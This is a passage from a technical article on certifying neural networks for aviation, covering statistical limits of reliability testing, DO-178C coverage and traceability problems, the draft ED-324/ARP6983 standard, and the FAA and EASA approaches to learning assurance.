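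A flat prior is a strange description of ignorance, since it gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour the same weight as a rate between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer with real prior beliefs. In one of their examples, the observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software has an even chance of lasting a million. The observer has to believe before the test that the chance is already 46%, so the test contributes almost nothing.

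Because the prior matters so much, some later work uses more than one. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation over a collection of priors. This keeps the assessor from choosing a conveniently optimistic prior, but it cannot make up for missing test hours.

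### Tests have to match the conditions of use

Both calculations assume that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the software will receive in service. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that test and service inputs must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If the operating records never include that combination but the new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail when that happens, however long it has previously run without failure.

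Suppose tests show that the software's failure probability is at most *p* under the conditions they sampled, but a fraction *w* of real use happens under other conditions. The software might fail every time in those other conditions, so the tests can only establish that the overall failure probability is at most (1 − *w*)*p* + *w*. If *p* is one in ten thousand and *w* is one in a thousand, this limit is about eleven in ten thousand, nearly all of it from the untested conditions.

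Engineers may not know which conditions are relevant. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors jammed those signals, the program soon stopped working properly. The calculations also require testers to detect every failure, which is difficult if nobody is sure what the correct output was.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) considers these assumptions unwarranted for most software. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. A program that stores a counter in 16 bits could work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, so its probability of failure is not constant. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) replies that such examples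 violate the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini likewise call it a textbook mistake to test a date-dependent program without sampling the dates on which it will run.

The defenders of testing are right about the mathematics, and the shutdown system at Sizewell B shows that some real systems come close enough to meeting its assumptions. But an engineer has to think of a condition, such as a leap year, before sampling it. The examples therefore weaken claims about complicated software in a changing environment more than they weaken the method itself.

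Another difficulty is that tests may resemble one another. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that in some scenarios an assessor should have less confidence after seeing no failures than after seeing a few. A plausible reason is that one would also expect no failures if the tests kept repeating nearly the same case.

### Faster tests and rarer events

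Simulation can run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system that receives one input an hour, at a tenth of a second per test, could reach their target in about 32 years instead of 1.14 million. They did not think this helped with flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second and testing each one takes about as long as the real event.

If 10,000 processors each simulated flight a thousand times faster than real time, they would complete 4.6 billion hours in about 19 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but they point out that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. If the simulator omits a type of sensor fault, none of the 4.6 billion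 hours will test how the network responds to it.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur. Plain simulation needs about 100 billion runs to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within roughly 10%. In importance sampling, the engineer draws each situation *x* from a distribution *q*(*x*) that favours trouble, and corrects for this by weighting each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is how likely the situation is in real use:

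P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail.

Suppose a sensor sticks on one landing in a million. An engineer simulates 100,000 landings with the sensor always stuck, and the spoilers misbehave on 100 of them. Each failure has a weight of one in a million, so the estimate is 100/100,000 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a billion landings. If the sensor really sticks once in 10,000 landings, the estimate is a hundred times too low. If the spoilers also misbehave in strong crosswinds when the sensor works, these runs would never reveal it. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states the general condition that *q*, the distribution from which the simulated cases are drawn, must cover every region where failure can occur.

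Some methods adapt *q* as failures occur in the simulation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents one that accurately estimated probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies another to simulated systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. These methods can make a simulation much more efficient, but the result still depends on whether the simulator and the probabilities *p*(*x*) are realistic.

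### Service history and the development process

The fleet already in service is another source of hours. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets worldwide and report that in nearly 30 years no such aircraft was lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year and all of them ran the same software, the fleet would still need 57 years to accumulate 4.6 billion hours. But the jets run many different programs, which their suppliers keep changing. Service history can support a numerical claim about software only if the hours come from the same version, on the same hardware, in the same kind of use, and every failure was recorded.

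Daniels and Tudor conclude more broadly from the record that following the standard has proved sufficient. They would use formal methods wherever practical, supported by testing and simulation, to provide evidence before software enters service. In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, but they object that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a vague statistical argument. To make it properly, someone would have to show that most of these systems really achieved a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and that following the standard was the reason.

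Their 1993 paper had already shown the limits of such an argument. Suppose a development process has produced *n* products and all of them met their targets. If the observer knew nothing about the process beforehand, the probability that the next product also succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. Past success with conventional software is weak evidence that a neural network will succeed, because developers train the network instead of writing it.

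Evidence about the development process can still help show that the software may contain no faults, which is the idea behind Rushby's probability of perfection. Littlewood and Strigini think the limit to what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can feasibly collect. Other authors often credit them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but they have never proposed one.

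### A held-out test set is the same experiment

Machine learning engineers evaluate a network on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples that they kept out of training. For a network that recognizes runways, each image is a trial that it gets right or wrong. Treating each input as a separate trial suits a frozen network that processes one image at a time better than it suits much ordinary software, because the network stores nothing between images.

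If the network makes no mistakes on *n* independent images, the zero-failure rule limits its error rate to about 4.6/*n* at 99% confidence. For a million images, that is 4.6 errors per million. Most networks make some mistakes, and then engineers can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate:

P(true error rate − measured error rate ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and *n* to a million gives ε = √(ln 100 / 2,000,000), or about 0.0015. A network that misreads 0.5% of the test images therefore has a true error rate below about 0.65%, with 99% confidence. The inequality is loose when errors are rare. With no mistakes in the million images, it would still allow an error rate of 0.15%, about 330 times the limit from the zero-failure rule.

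These rates are per image, while the aviation targets are per flight hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a network that reads a million test images perfectly could still misread about one image every six hours. The aircraft may be able to tolerate a single misread image, but it is a more serious problem that successive images of one approach are almost identical. A million images are about 28 hours of video, or some 330 approaches of five minutes each. If each approach counts as only one independent trial, a perfect record still allows errors in up to about 1.4% of approaches.

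The calculation is valid only if the engineers fixed the network before measuring it on the test images. If they compare *k* networks on the same images and keep the best, they have to replace ln(1/*a*) with ln(*k*/*a*), because any of the *k* might have scored well by luck. Comparing a thousand networks only raises ε from 0.0015 to 0.0024.

Training is also a choice among networks, but from a vastly larger number. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to measure it, and EASA's guidance on learning assurance has an objective on the subject. If engineers want to calculate such a bound from the training images themselves, *k* has to include every network that training could have produced. With *d* weights of 32 bits each, there are 2^(32*d*) possible settings, and the formula becomes

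ε = √((32d × ln 2 + ln(1/a)) / 2n).

With a million training images, ε is about 0.105 for a network with 1,000 weights, so its true error rate could be as much as 10.5 percentage points above the measured one. For a network with ten million weights, ε is about 10.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Reducing the larger network's ε to 0.01, or one percentage point, would take about a trillion images.

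A more refined approach replaces the count of settings with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the network can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern as its weights vary. This also tends to grow with the number of weights. A large network may have settings that memorize all the training labels and do badly on everything else, and a bound that covers every setting has to allow for them, even if training found a much better one. Large networks often do well on new images even when the bound is useless. Engineers can avoid the problem by testing the finished network on images it has never seen, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives the same 0.0015 whether the network has a thousand weights or ten million.

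## Why do the existing software rules not fit a neural network?

A held-out test set measures how often a finished network is wrong, but DO-178C requires the developer to show how each part of the software follows from a requirement and that the tests exercised all of it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) found in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that the objectives on planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority hardly depend on the technology, so much of the standard carries over to networks. But the objectives for development and verification fit networks poorly because they assume that a person wrote each part of the program for a reason.

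### Weights that trace to no requirement

DO-178C requires traceability in both directions. An engineer must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check that code and the results of those tests. The engineer must also be able to trace each line of code back to a requirement, which is how a team finds code that no requirement calls for. In the spoiler program, the condition "weight on wheels" traces to the requirement that mentions it.

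A network trained to do the same job would contain weights, such as 0.731 on the connection between two units. No requirement led to that number. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts all of them together, a little at a time, until the outputs fit the examples. A second run from a different random start would produce a network with different weights that might work just as well.

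*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the problem from the point of view of Xwing, a company that develops autonomous flight. A model may have millions of parameters, and the input determines which of them affect the output. Engineers can derive a conventional flight controller's parameters from physics, but a network's parameters come only from examples. The network's middle layers also compute quantities that have no agreed meaning, so reading them does not help engineers understand the network. Durand et al. conclude that engineers should trace the training data to the requirements, since the data produced the parameters.

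### Data in place of a specification

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017), a paper about self-driving cars, describes training data as an implicit specification. A contract for a spoiler function can define the output for every permitted input, whereas a set of labelled images defines the right output only for those images, and training determines how the network responds to any others.

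Their own experiment shows that training data free of dangerous examples does not guarantee a safe network. They checked that a set of highway data contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre, then used it to train several networks of different sizes to suggest how a car should move. They then tried to calculate the fastest leftward movement that each network could suggest while another vehicle was on the left. For the five networks where the calculation finished, the answer ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, and only some of the networks met the safety requirement.

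If data serve as requirements, someone has to review them as requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Runway Sign Classifier*, for a system that reads airport signs through a camera on the aircraft. They wrote requirements for images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They then tagged every image with its conditions and used a tool to count the images for each tag. Of 552 images, 228 showed fair weather, 96 fog and 48 snow.

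Those conditions can combine in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 ways, so at least 744 combinations had no image. Counting the images for each condition separately does not show whether the data include fog at dusk in San Diego. Testers of ordinary software also leave most combinations untested, but they can read the code to see which conditions interact.

### Behaviour that a code review cannot show

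If every holding-position sign in the training images stands in front of grass, the network may learn to respond partly to the grass and miss a sign that stands on concrete. A reviewer who reads the source code will find the same loops of multiplication and addition as if the network had learned to recognize the sign itself. The unwanted behaviour comes from the numbers learned in training, and there is no extraneous code to remove because the program needs every line.

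DO-178C covers files of numbers that change what a program does, such as configuration tables, and calls them parameter data items. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating a network's weights as a parameter data item. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a short table, but they judged it impossible for a large network and ruled the option out.

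Durand and his co-authors add that a small change in a network's input can cause a large change in its output. They think a deliberate attack is unlikely to alter how a whole airport looks to a camera, but small variations also occur in normal operation. A reviewer of ordinary code can look for the branch that makes an output jump, but in a network the jump results from many weights acting together.

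### Full coverage from two tests

Structural coverage does not expose such behaviour either. Consider a network with six layers of 50 ReLU units. A programmer could write all six layers as one short loop:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        s = constant + sum of (weight × input)
        if s < 0 then s = 0
        pass s to the next layer
```

Apart from the loop counters, the only branch is the line that replaces a negative sum with zero, and all 300 units share it. One test input runs that line 300 times, so it takes the branch both ways unless all 300 sums fall on the same side of zero, in which case a second test can cover the other side. The decision contains a single condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. One or two tests are therefore enough for the structural coverage that Level A requires. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment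 in which a single random input achieved 100% code coverage of a network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the same point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

The whole network reduces to a different linear formula for each pattern of active and inactive units (inactive units output zero). With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

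Many of these patterns can never occur. If the network has five inputs, the 50 units of one layer can divide a region of the input space into at most 2,369,936 parts, the most that 50 flat cuts can make in five dimensions. Six layers then allow at most 2,369,936⁶ patterns, about 1.8 × 10³⁸. Testing one input from each, at a million tests a second, could take more than 10²⁴ years. The two tests that achieved full coverage exercised at most two patterns.

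Even if an engineer replaced every weight with a random number, the code would not change, and the same two tests would very probably still achieve full coverage.

The programmer could instead write out each unit separately, with its own branch. Cheng and colleagues argue that MC/DC then becomes intractable, because the possible branch combinations grow exponentially with the number of units, while a network with smooth units has no branches and needs only one test. They are right about smooth units, but for ReLU units they seem to have counted paths through the whole program instead of branches. DO-178C does not require testers to cover every path, even in ordinary software. MC/DC requires each of the 300 branches to go both ways, which might not take many tests, although it can be hard to find an input that switches a particular unit. MC/DC still fails as a measure, because two versions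 of the code for the same network, with identical outputs, can need very different tests.

Researchers have proposed coverage measures for neural networks. The simplest, neuron coverage, is the share of units that at least one test activates. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC by treating a unit in one layer as the condition and a unit in the next as the decision. Testers look for pairs of inputs showing that the first unit alone can change the second. Six layers of 50 units contain 12,500 such pairs of units, which is a lot to test but far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) considers measures of this kind more likely to enter certification because they resemble the ones engineers already use.

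Resemblance to code coverage may be a poor reason to adopt coverage measures for neural networks. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), a condition in an ordinary program describes a situation somebody meant to distinguish, but nobody can dictate what a single unit in a network represents. When a test set failed to exercise wheel spin in the spoiler program, the gap pointed to a missing requirement. When no test activates a unit, the engineer cannot tell whether the tests, the data or the network needs correcting.

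### Workarounds at Levels D and C

Dmitriev and colleagues rely on the shorter list of objectives at Level D to make a network comply with the existing rules. In their workflow, engineers train the network during system design, then give it to the software team as low-level requirements. It can serve as requirements because a trained network is a formula that a programmer can turn into code. The idea comes from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, which lets an executable model of the design serve as low-level requirements.

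Level D has no objectives for verifying low-level requirements or for structural coverage, so the objectives that a network cannot meet do not apply. The engineers still trained the network from requirements written in ordinary language, and testers can check the program against those requirements in the usual way. The paper concludes that a developer can meet every Level D objective by standard methods. Meeting them does not help anyone understand the network better, but this is acceptable because a Level D failure has only minor effects.

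Level C adds low-level requirements, traceability and statement coverage. The runway sign classifier is an attempt to meet Level C. Its designers describe three versions. The first shows signs to the pilots and needs Level D. The second can warn the crew or apply the brakes if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance, and needs Level C. The third supports fully autonomous taxiing and needs Level B or A.

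In the second version, two networks process the same scene, and a conventional program called the safety monitor compares their answers. The team made the networks as different as it could, with different people developing each one. One has 19 layers, is written in MATLAB and was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear. The other has 50 layers, is written in Python and was trained on images from another simulator, X-Plane. The monitor forwards an answer only if both networks identify the same sign and draw roughly the same box around it. Because of this cross-check, the designers claim Level C for the whole system while developing each network only to Level D.

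To compare two boxes, the monitor divides the area they share by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not touch score 0. The team set the threshold at 0.32 so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. This threshold is lenient, because two boxes of equal size offset by half their width would still count as a match. They share half a box and cover one and a half, which gives a score of 0.33.

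Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that first apply at Level C. They count 14 as met directly. Another four concern tests of the executable code, which the team ran on the network model instead. The remaining five include traceability to high-level requirements and statement coverage. The team could not meet these five as written, and argues that the architecture's second network and monitor compensate.

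That substitution depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. The published argument relies on the steps taken to make them different and includes no measured rate of joint errors. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that separate development is enough to keep such errors rare. Both networks also learned only from simulated images, not from images of real signs. The case study gives reasonable support for the claim that a Level C argument can be built, but no authority had to decide whether to accept it.

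The method gets harder to apply above Level C. Under the usual allocation rules for aircraft systems, two independent components can each be one level below the function they share. A Level B function would therefore need two Level C networks. Each of those networks would have to meet the objectives that the team needed a second network to satisfy. The designers left autonomous taxiing to future work. Even the Level C argument may not be accepted in Europe, because Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. It is unclear whether EASA would apply this restriction to a pair of redundant networks.

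The amount of testing required is another reason to stop at Level C. In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues assign Level C to a network that detects runways while conventional systems monitor its output. They allow it to miss the runway on one approach in 10,000. By the zero-failure rule, about 46,000 independent approaches without a miss would support that rate at 99% confidence. They allow Level B functions one failure in ten million approaches, which would take about 46 million independent approaches without a failure to support at the same confidence.

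### The joint gap analysis

In 2019, the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Its first publication was a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 at SAE and ER-022 at EUROCAE. According to SAE International, the analysis was meant to find out how and why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for such systems.

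According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the analysis covers the standards for whole systems and electronic hardware as well as DO-178C, and finds that none of them was designed for behaviour specified by data. It also covers the mismatches over requirements, traceability and unintended behaviour, and the question of how a developer could know that the training data are sufficient. Another concern is that engineers usually describe a network's performance in probabilities, while the conventional systems around it are designed for definite values. Designers have to allow for that uncertainty wherever the network connects to those systems, including in safety analysis and in-flight monitoring. The committee concluded that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

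### The draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The committee then began to write a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It described Draft 7 to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue covers neural networks in airborne and air traffic systems, but only those that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use. It stops at Level C, so an applicant cannot use it if the hazard analysis calls for Level B or A. It also excludes information security and human factors.

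The central unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. In a camera system, the constituent might include both the neural network and the step that resizes each image. It sits between the system and the individual pieces of software and hardware, so the existing standards still apply to the system above it and to the software and hardware below it.

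Its life cycle is shaped like a W. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements and design running down one side and verification up the other. The W adds a V for learning before the V for implementation. In the first V, developers define the constituent's requirements and logical architecture, collect and prepare data, split them into training, validation and test sets, and train the model. In the second, they turn the trained model into software or hardware under the usual standards and integrate it into the aircraft.

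Verification in the first V must confirm that the datasets, the descriptions of the data processing and the trained model meet their requirements. A separate validation process checks that the requirements are correct and complete. The number of objectives and the evidence required for them depend on how serious a failure would be.

Developers must also show that the model performs on the aircraft's computer as it did after training. They usually train it on powerful machines with software that cannot run in an aircraft, and converting the model for the aircraft's computer can change it slightly. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers have to assess this after integrating the software and hardware, because they cannot check it on one piece alone.

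The committee's presentation does not mention formal methods, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list them only among the techniques that EASA is exploring. DO-178C still governs the code that runs the model, so a developer could presumably use DO-333 to prove that this code multiplies and adds the stored numbers correctly. That proof would not show whether the numbers themselves are right. The committee says it bases safety on performance against thresholds and accepted errors, which favours measurement on test data. The final text could still give credit for proofs about the model itself, but nothing made public so far defines how an applicant would earn it.

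By early October 2026, neither SAE nor EUROCAE had published the standard. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited wider comment that August, when the committee expected to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, released in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

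### The FAA's case-by-case approach

While the committee works on a common standard, the FAA has been settling the question one project at a time. It uses issue papers, in which the agency and an applicant record how they will resolve an issue that existing guidance does not cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize the principles behind this approach, which the FAA set out in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. Applicants should use the existing safety processes unless these are clearly insufficient. They should start with narrow functions of low criticality and gain experience where less is at risk, for example on uncrewed or cargo aircraft. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and will begin with learned systems.

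The first notable case was Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it as a Level D trial because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain (the stated range of conditions in which it must work), an account of the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence for several types of equipment.

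Bezzecchi and his co-authors think the case shows that existing processes can certify new machine learning algorithms. That goes further than the issue paper, which records only an agreement on what evidence would be enough for one advisory function. Cofer also works for Collins. Neural networks are in a similar position to formal methods before DO-333, when each applicant had to negotiate its own terms.

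The FAA's own research has since recommended standards and certification processes written specifically for AI, which is closer to the European position than the roadmap's preference for existing methods. The recommendation comes from *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The report also assesses current verification methods and run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches the learned component during flight and can switch to a backup.

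Another FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), explores an alternative to the objectives of DO-178C. It uses three Overarching Properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis of an alternative means of compliance. Intent requires the applicant to show that the defined behaviour is what the aircraft needs, and Correctness requires the applicant to show that the product behaves as defined. Innocuity requires that anything else the product does is harmless, which suits a network better than a search for extraneous code. The study applies these properties to an imaginary system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The team assumed Level A to make the exercise demanding, after an earlier attempt at Level D. Their report does not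 represent FAA policy, and they accept that the method needs more work.

In Europe, EASA set out to publish guidance before approving the first applications. Its approach differs from the FAA's in emphasis, because EASA also agrees special conditions with early applicants, and the FAA takes part in the work on ED-324. A common standard would let an applicant prepare one body of evidence for both authorities, but it takes years to write. If ED-324 appears in December 2026, it will have taken about seven years, roughly as long as the revision that produced DO-178C. An issue paper can settle a single case sooner, but it leaves the next applicant less certain about what the authority will accept.

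EASA's main concern about the draft is whether it will be ready in time to support its own rulemaking. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network that flies. In meetings with industry, it has described the characteristics it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. These include how closely the outputs match the expected ones, the statistical error to expect in use, how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. An engineer can measure most of these without tracing individual weights, but the applicant still has to decide what values would be good enough.

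## What does EASA ask for under learning assurance?

EASA named its approach learning assurance and presented it in a draft concept paper in 2021. The agency has drawn up its own list of characteristics for a developer to demonstrate, with the evidence it expects for each. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA's reasoning that assurance should shift to the data and the learning, and that the main challenge is to guarantee that a network trained on samples will perform adequately on data outside those samples.

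EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. The paper sets out numbered objectives, most with an "anticipated" means of compliance, EASA's current suggestion for meeting the objective. The guidance covers only models that developers freeze before use, and EASA will not yet accept a system that keeps learning in service.

### Requirements and the operational design domain

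EASA arranges the work in a W-shaped process, like the one in the draft ED-324. For a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach, developers begin as they would with any other equipment, by passing requirements down from the aircraft to the system and then to the part that contains the network. These requirements state what the network must do, how well it must perform and how it connects to the rest of the system.

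The developers then define the network's operational design domain (ODD). The whole system has an operational domain, described by parameters such as altitude, time of day and weather. The ODD refines this domain and adds parameters that matter only to the network, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's. For example, the landing system might have to work in visibility down to 800 metres, while the ODD stops at 1,500 metres because the network performs too poorly in thicker fog. Something else must guide the aircraft when visibility is between those two limits, so EASA also wants requirements for monitoring whether the network is inside its ODD.

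Parameter ranges can depend on one another, as when the visibility limit is higher at night. EASA expects experts in the system and in the network's development to review the parameters, their ranges and these dependencies. If they overlook a parameter, such as water on the lens, nobody will deliberately collect data for it or test it. An overlooked parameter is like a missing requirement in ordinary software, and is just as hard for a tool to find.

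### Complete and representative data

The next step is data management, in which the developers write requirements for the data, such as its accuracy, labelling and protection against corruption. They must also be able to trace each data set back to its source and reproduce every operation on it. This gives the data some of the traceability that individual weights lack.

EASA asks for data that are complete, meaning they cover the whole ODD, and representative, meaning they follow the distribution of conditions in service. One way to check completeness is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the examples in each, but six parameters with ten ranges each produce a million boxes. For representativeness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare distributions, but it warns that these may be too shallow for images because nobody can list every possible background.

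Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one approach in a thousand is foggy, a representative set of 10,000 approaches contains about ten foggy ones, too few to establish much about performance in fog. Adding 1,000 more foggy approaches would make the data more complete but less representative, and the error rate measured on the whole set would no longer estimate the rate in service. The developers could correct for this by weighting the results, as in importance sampling, if they know how common fog is in service.

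They then divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to determine the weights, the validation set to choose between candidate networks, and the test set to measure the final network's performance. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two. This condition is too weak for video, because nearly identical consecutive images count as different data points. A careful developer would put all the images from any one approach in the same set.

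EASA ideally wants test data from the real world, with synthetic data for conditions such as the edge of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, networks that imitate a slower program. Their test data may come entirely from an accurate model. Collins's cruise level function seems to be a surrogate model.

### From training to the aircraft's computer

Before training, the developers choose the type of network, the learning algorithm, and the metrics for performance, stability and robustness. They also set an acceptable level for each metric, which EASA leaves to the applicant because it depends on the use. The developers then train several candidates, select one with the validation set and measure it on the test set. If the result is poor, they can return to the data or the training, but they may then need a new test set, because the first test's results would influence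 their choice of the next network.

Once the trained network passes, the developers record a final description of it, and the second V of the W begins. They convert the network into a form the aircraft's computer can run, adapt it to the available memory and processing power, and build it as software or hardware. EASA expects existing guidance, including AMC 20-115D and therefore DO-178C, to cover most of this work. Graphics processors will need new guidance because their timing can be hard to predict.

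The developers then verify the implemented network, first by itself and then integrated with the system and its sensors. The last step, which EASA calls "verification of verification", confirms that they completed all the earlier checks. These include a required evaluation of the network's performance over all pairs of ODD parameters. This evaluation serves a similar purpose to structural coverage in DO-178C, but measures how much of the ODD the tests cover rather than how much of the code.

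Covering pairs takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. The 1,296 combinations of conditions for the runway sign classifier contain only 166 pairs of values, such as fog at dusk. The classifier's images could include every pair and still omit a combination of three values, such as fog at dusk in San Diego.

### Statistical and formal evidence for the trained network

The objectives most relevant to testing and proof have the prefix LM (learning process) or IMP (implementation). The table pairs each LM objective with the closest IMP objective.

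| Trained network | Evidence EASA anticipates | Implemented network |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04: give generalisation bounds | Statistical theory, or statistics from a large test set | No separate objective |
| LM-09: measure performance | Results on the test set | IMP-08: measure it again |
| LM-10: verify against requirements | Tests, with an analysis showing that they cover every requirement | IMP-11: repeat after integration |
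| LM-11: analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Analysis of how changes in the data or settings affect training | None, since training is over |
| LM-12: verify the stability of the network | Test cases across the whole ODD | IMP-09: verify it again |
| LM-13: verify robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, possibly with formal methods | IMP-10: test it again |
| LM-14: verify the generalisation bounds | Statistics from the test set | No separate objective |
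| No direct equivalent | Specific methods, such as formal ones | IMP-06: show that implementation preserved the network's properties |

LM-04 requires the applicant to set a numerical limit on the difference between the errors seen in development and those expected in service, and to state the probability that the difference is below that limit. EASA refers applicants to statistical learning theory but concedes that the theory's bounds are often too loose for large networks. Until the theory improves, EASA suggests calculating bounds from a large test set.

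That makes LM-14 partly redundant. Under it, the applicant checks the bound on the test set, which is useful if the bound came from theory but adds almost nothing if it came from that same test set.

The engineers who assess the safety of the whole system receive the performance figure from LM-09 and have to convert it from a rate per image into a rate per flight hour. LM-10 more closely resembles ordinary software testing under DO-178C, because the applicant derives tests from requirements. But a tester can check a requirement such as "locate the runway to within one metre" only on images for which someone has measured the right answer. These images are a sample, so the evidence is still statistical.

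LM-11 concerns the training process. Developers might remove some of the training images, alter some labels or start from different random weights, then train again and compare the networks. If performance varies widely, a good result may have been luck. The FAA's complaint that ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers build a network would also apply to this objective.

### Stability, robustness and local proofs

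EASA distinguishes stability under ordinary input disturbances, such as sensor noise, from robustness under adverse conditions. Robustness tests include rare situations within the operational design domain (ODD), inputs from outside it, and adversarial cases, which the requirements do not describe but which might disrupt the network.

For a network *f*, an input *x* and any disturbance *d* up to a permitted size, stability means

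|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable change in the output. A toy network with two inputs shows how a proof of this works. Let its output be

max(0, 2x − y) − max(0, x + y − 1).

At *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, the two units give 1.5 and 0.5, so the output is 1. If noise can change each input by up to 0.1, the first unit lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic then puts the output between 0.5 and 1.5, which proves that it changes by no more than 0.5.

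A more exact method can give a tighter bound. Both units stay active throughout this range, so the formula reduces to *x* − 2*y* + 1, and the output must lie between 0.7 and 1.3. If the requirement allows a change of 0.4, the exact calculation can prove that the network meets it, but interval arithmetic cannot. Both methods cover every possible disturbance of up to 0.1.

However, the proof applies only around that one input. In its guidance on LM-13, EASA calls formal methods "a promising MOC" (means of compliance) but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". To cover the whole ODD, developers would have to divide it into small regions and prove the property in each. Dividing three inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, into regions 0.02 wide gives 125,000 regions. At one second per proof, that takes about 35 hours on a single processor. Six inputs give 15.6 billion regions and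 would take almost 500 years. A tool that can handle larger regions needs fewer of them, but getting an answer for each is harder.

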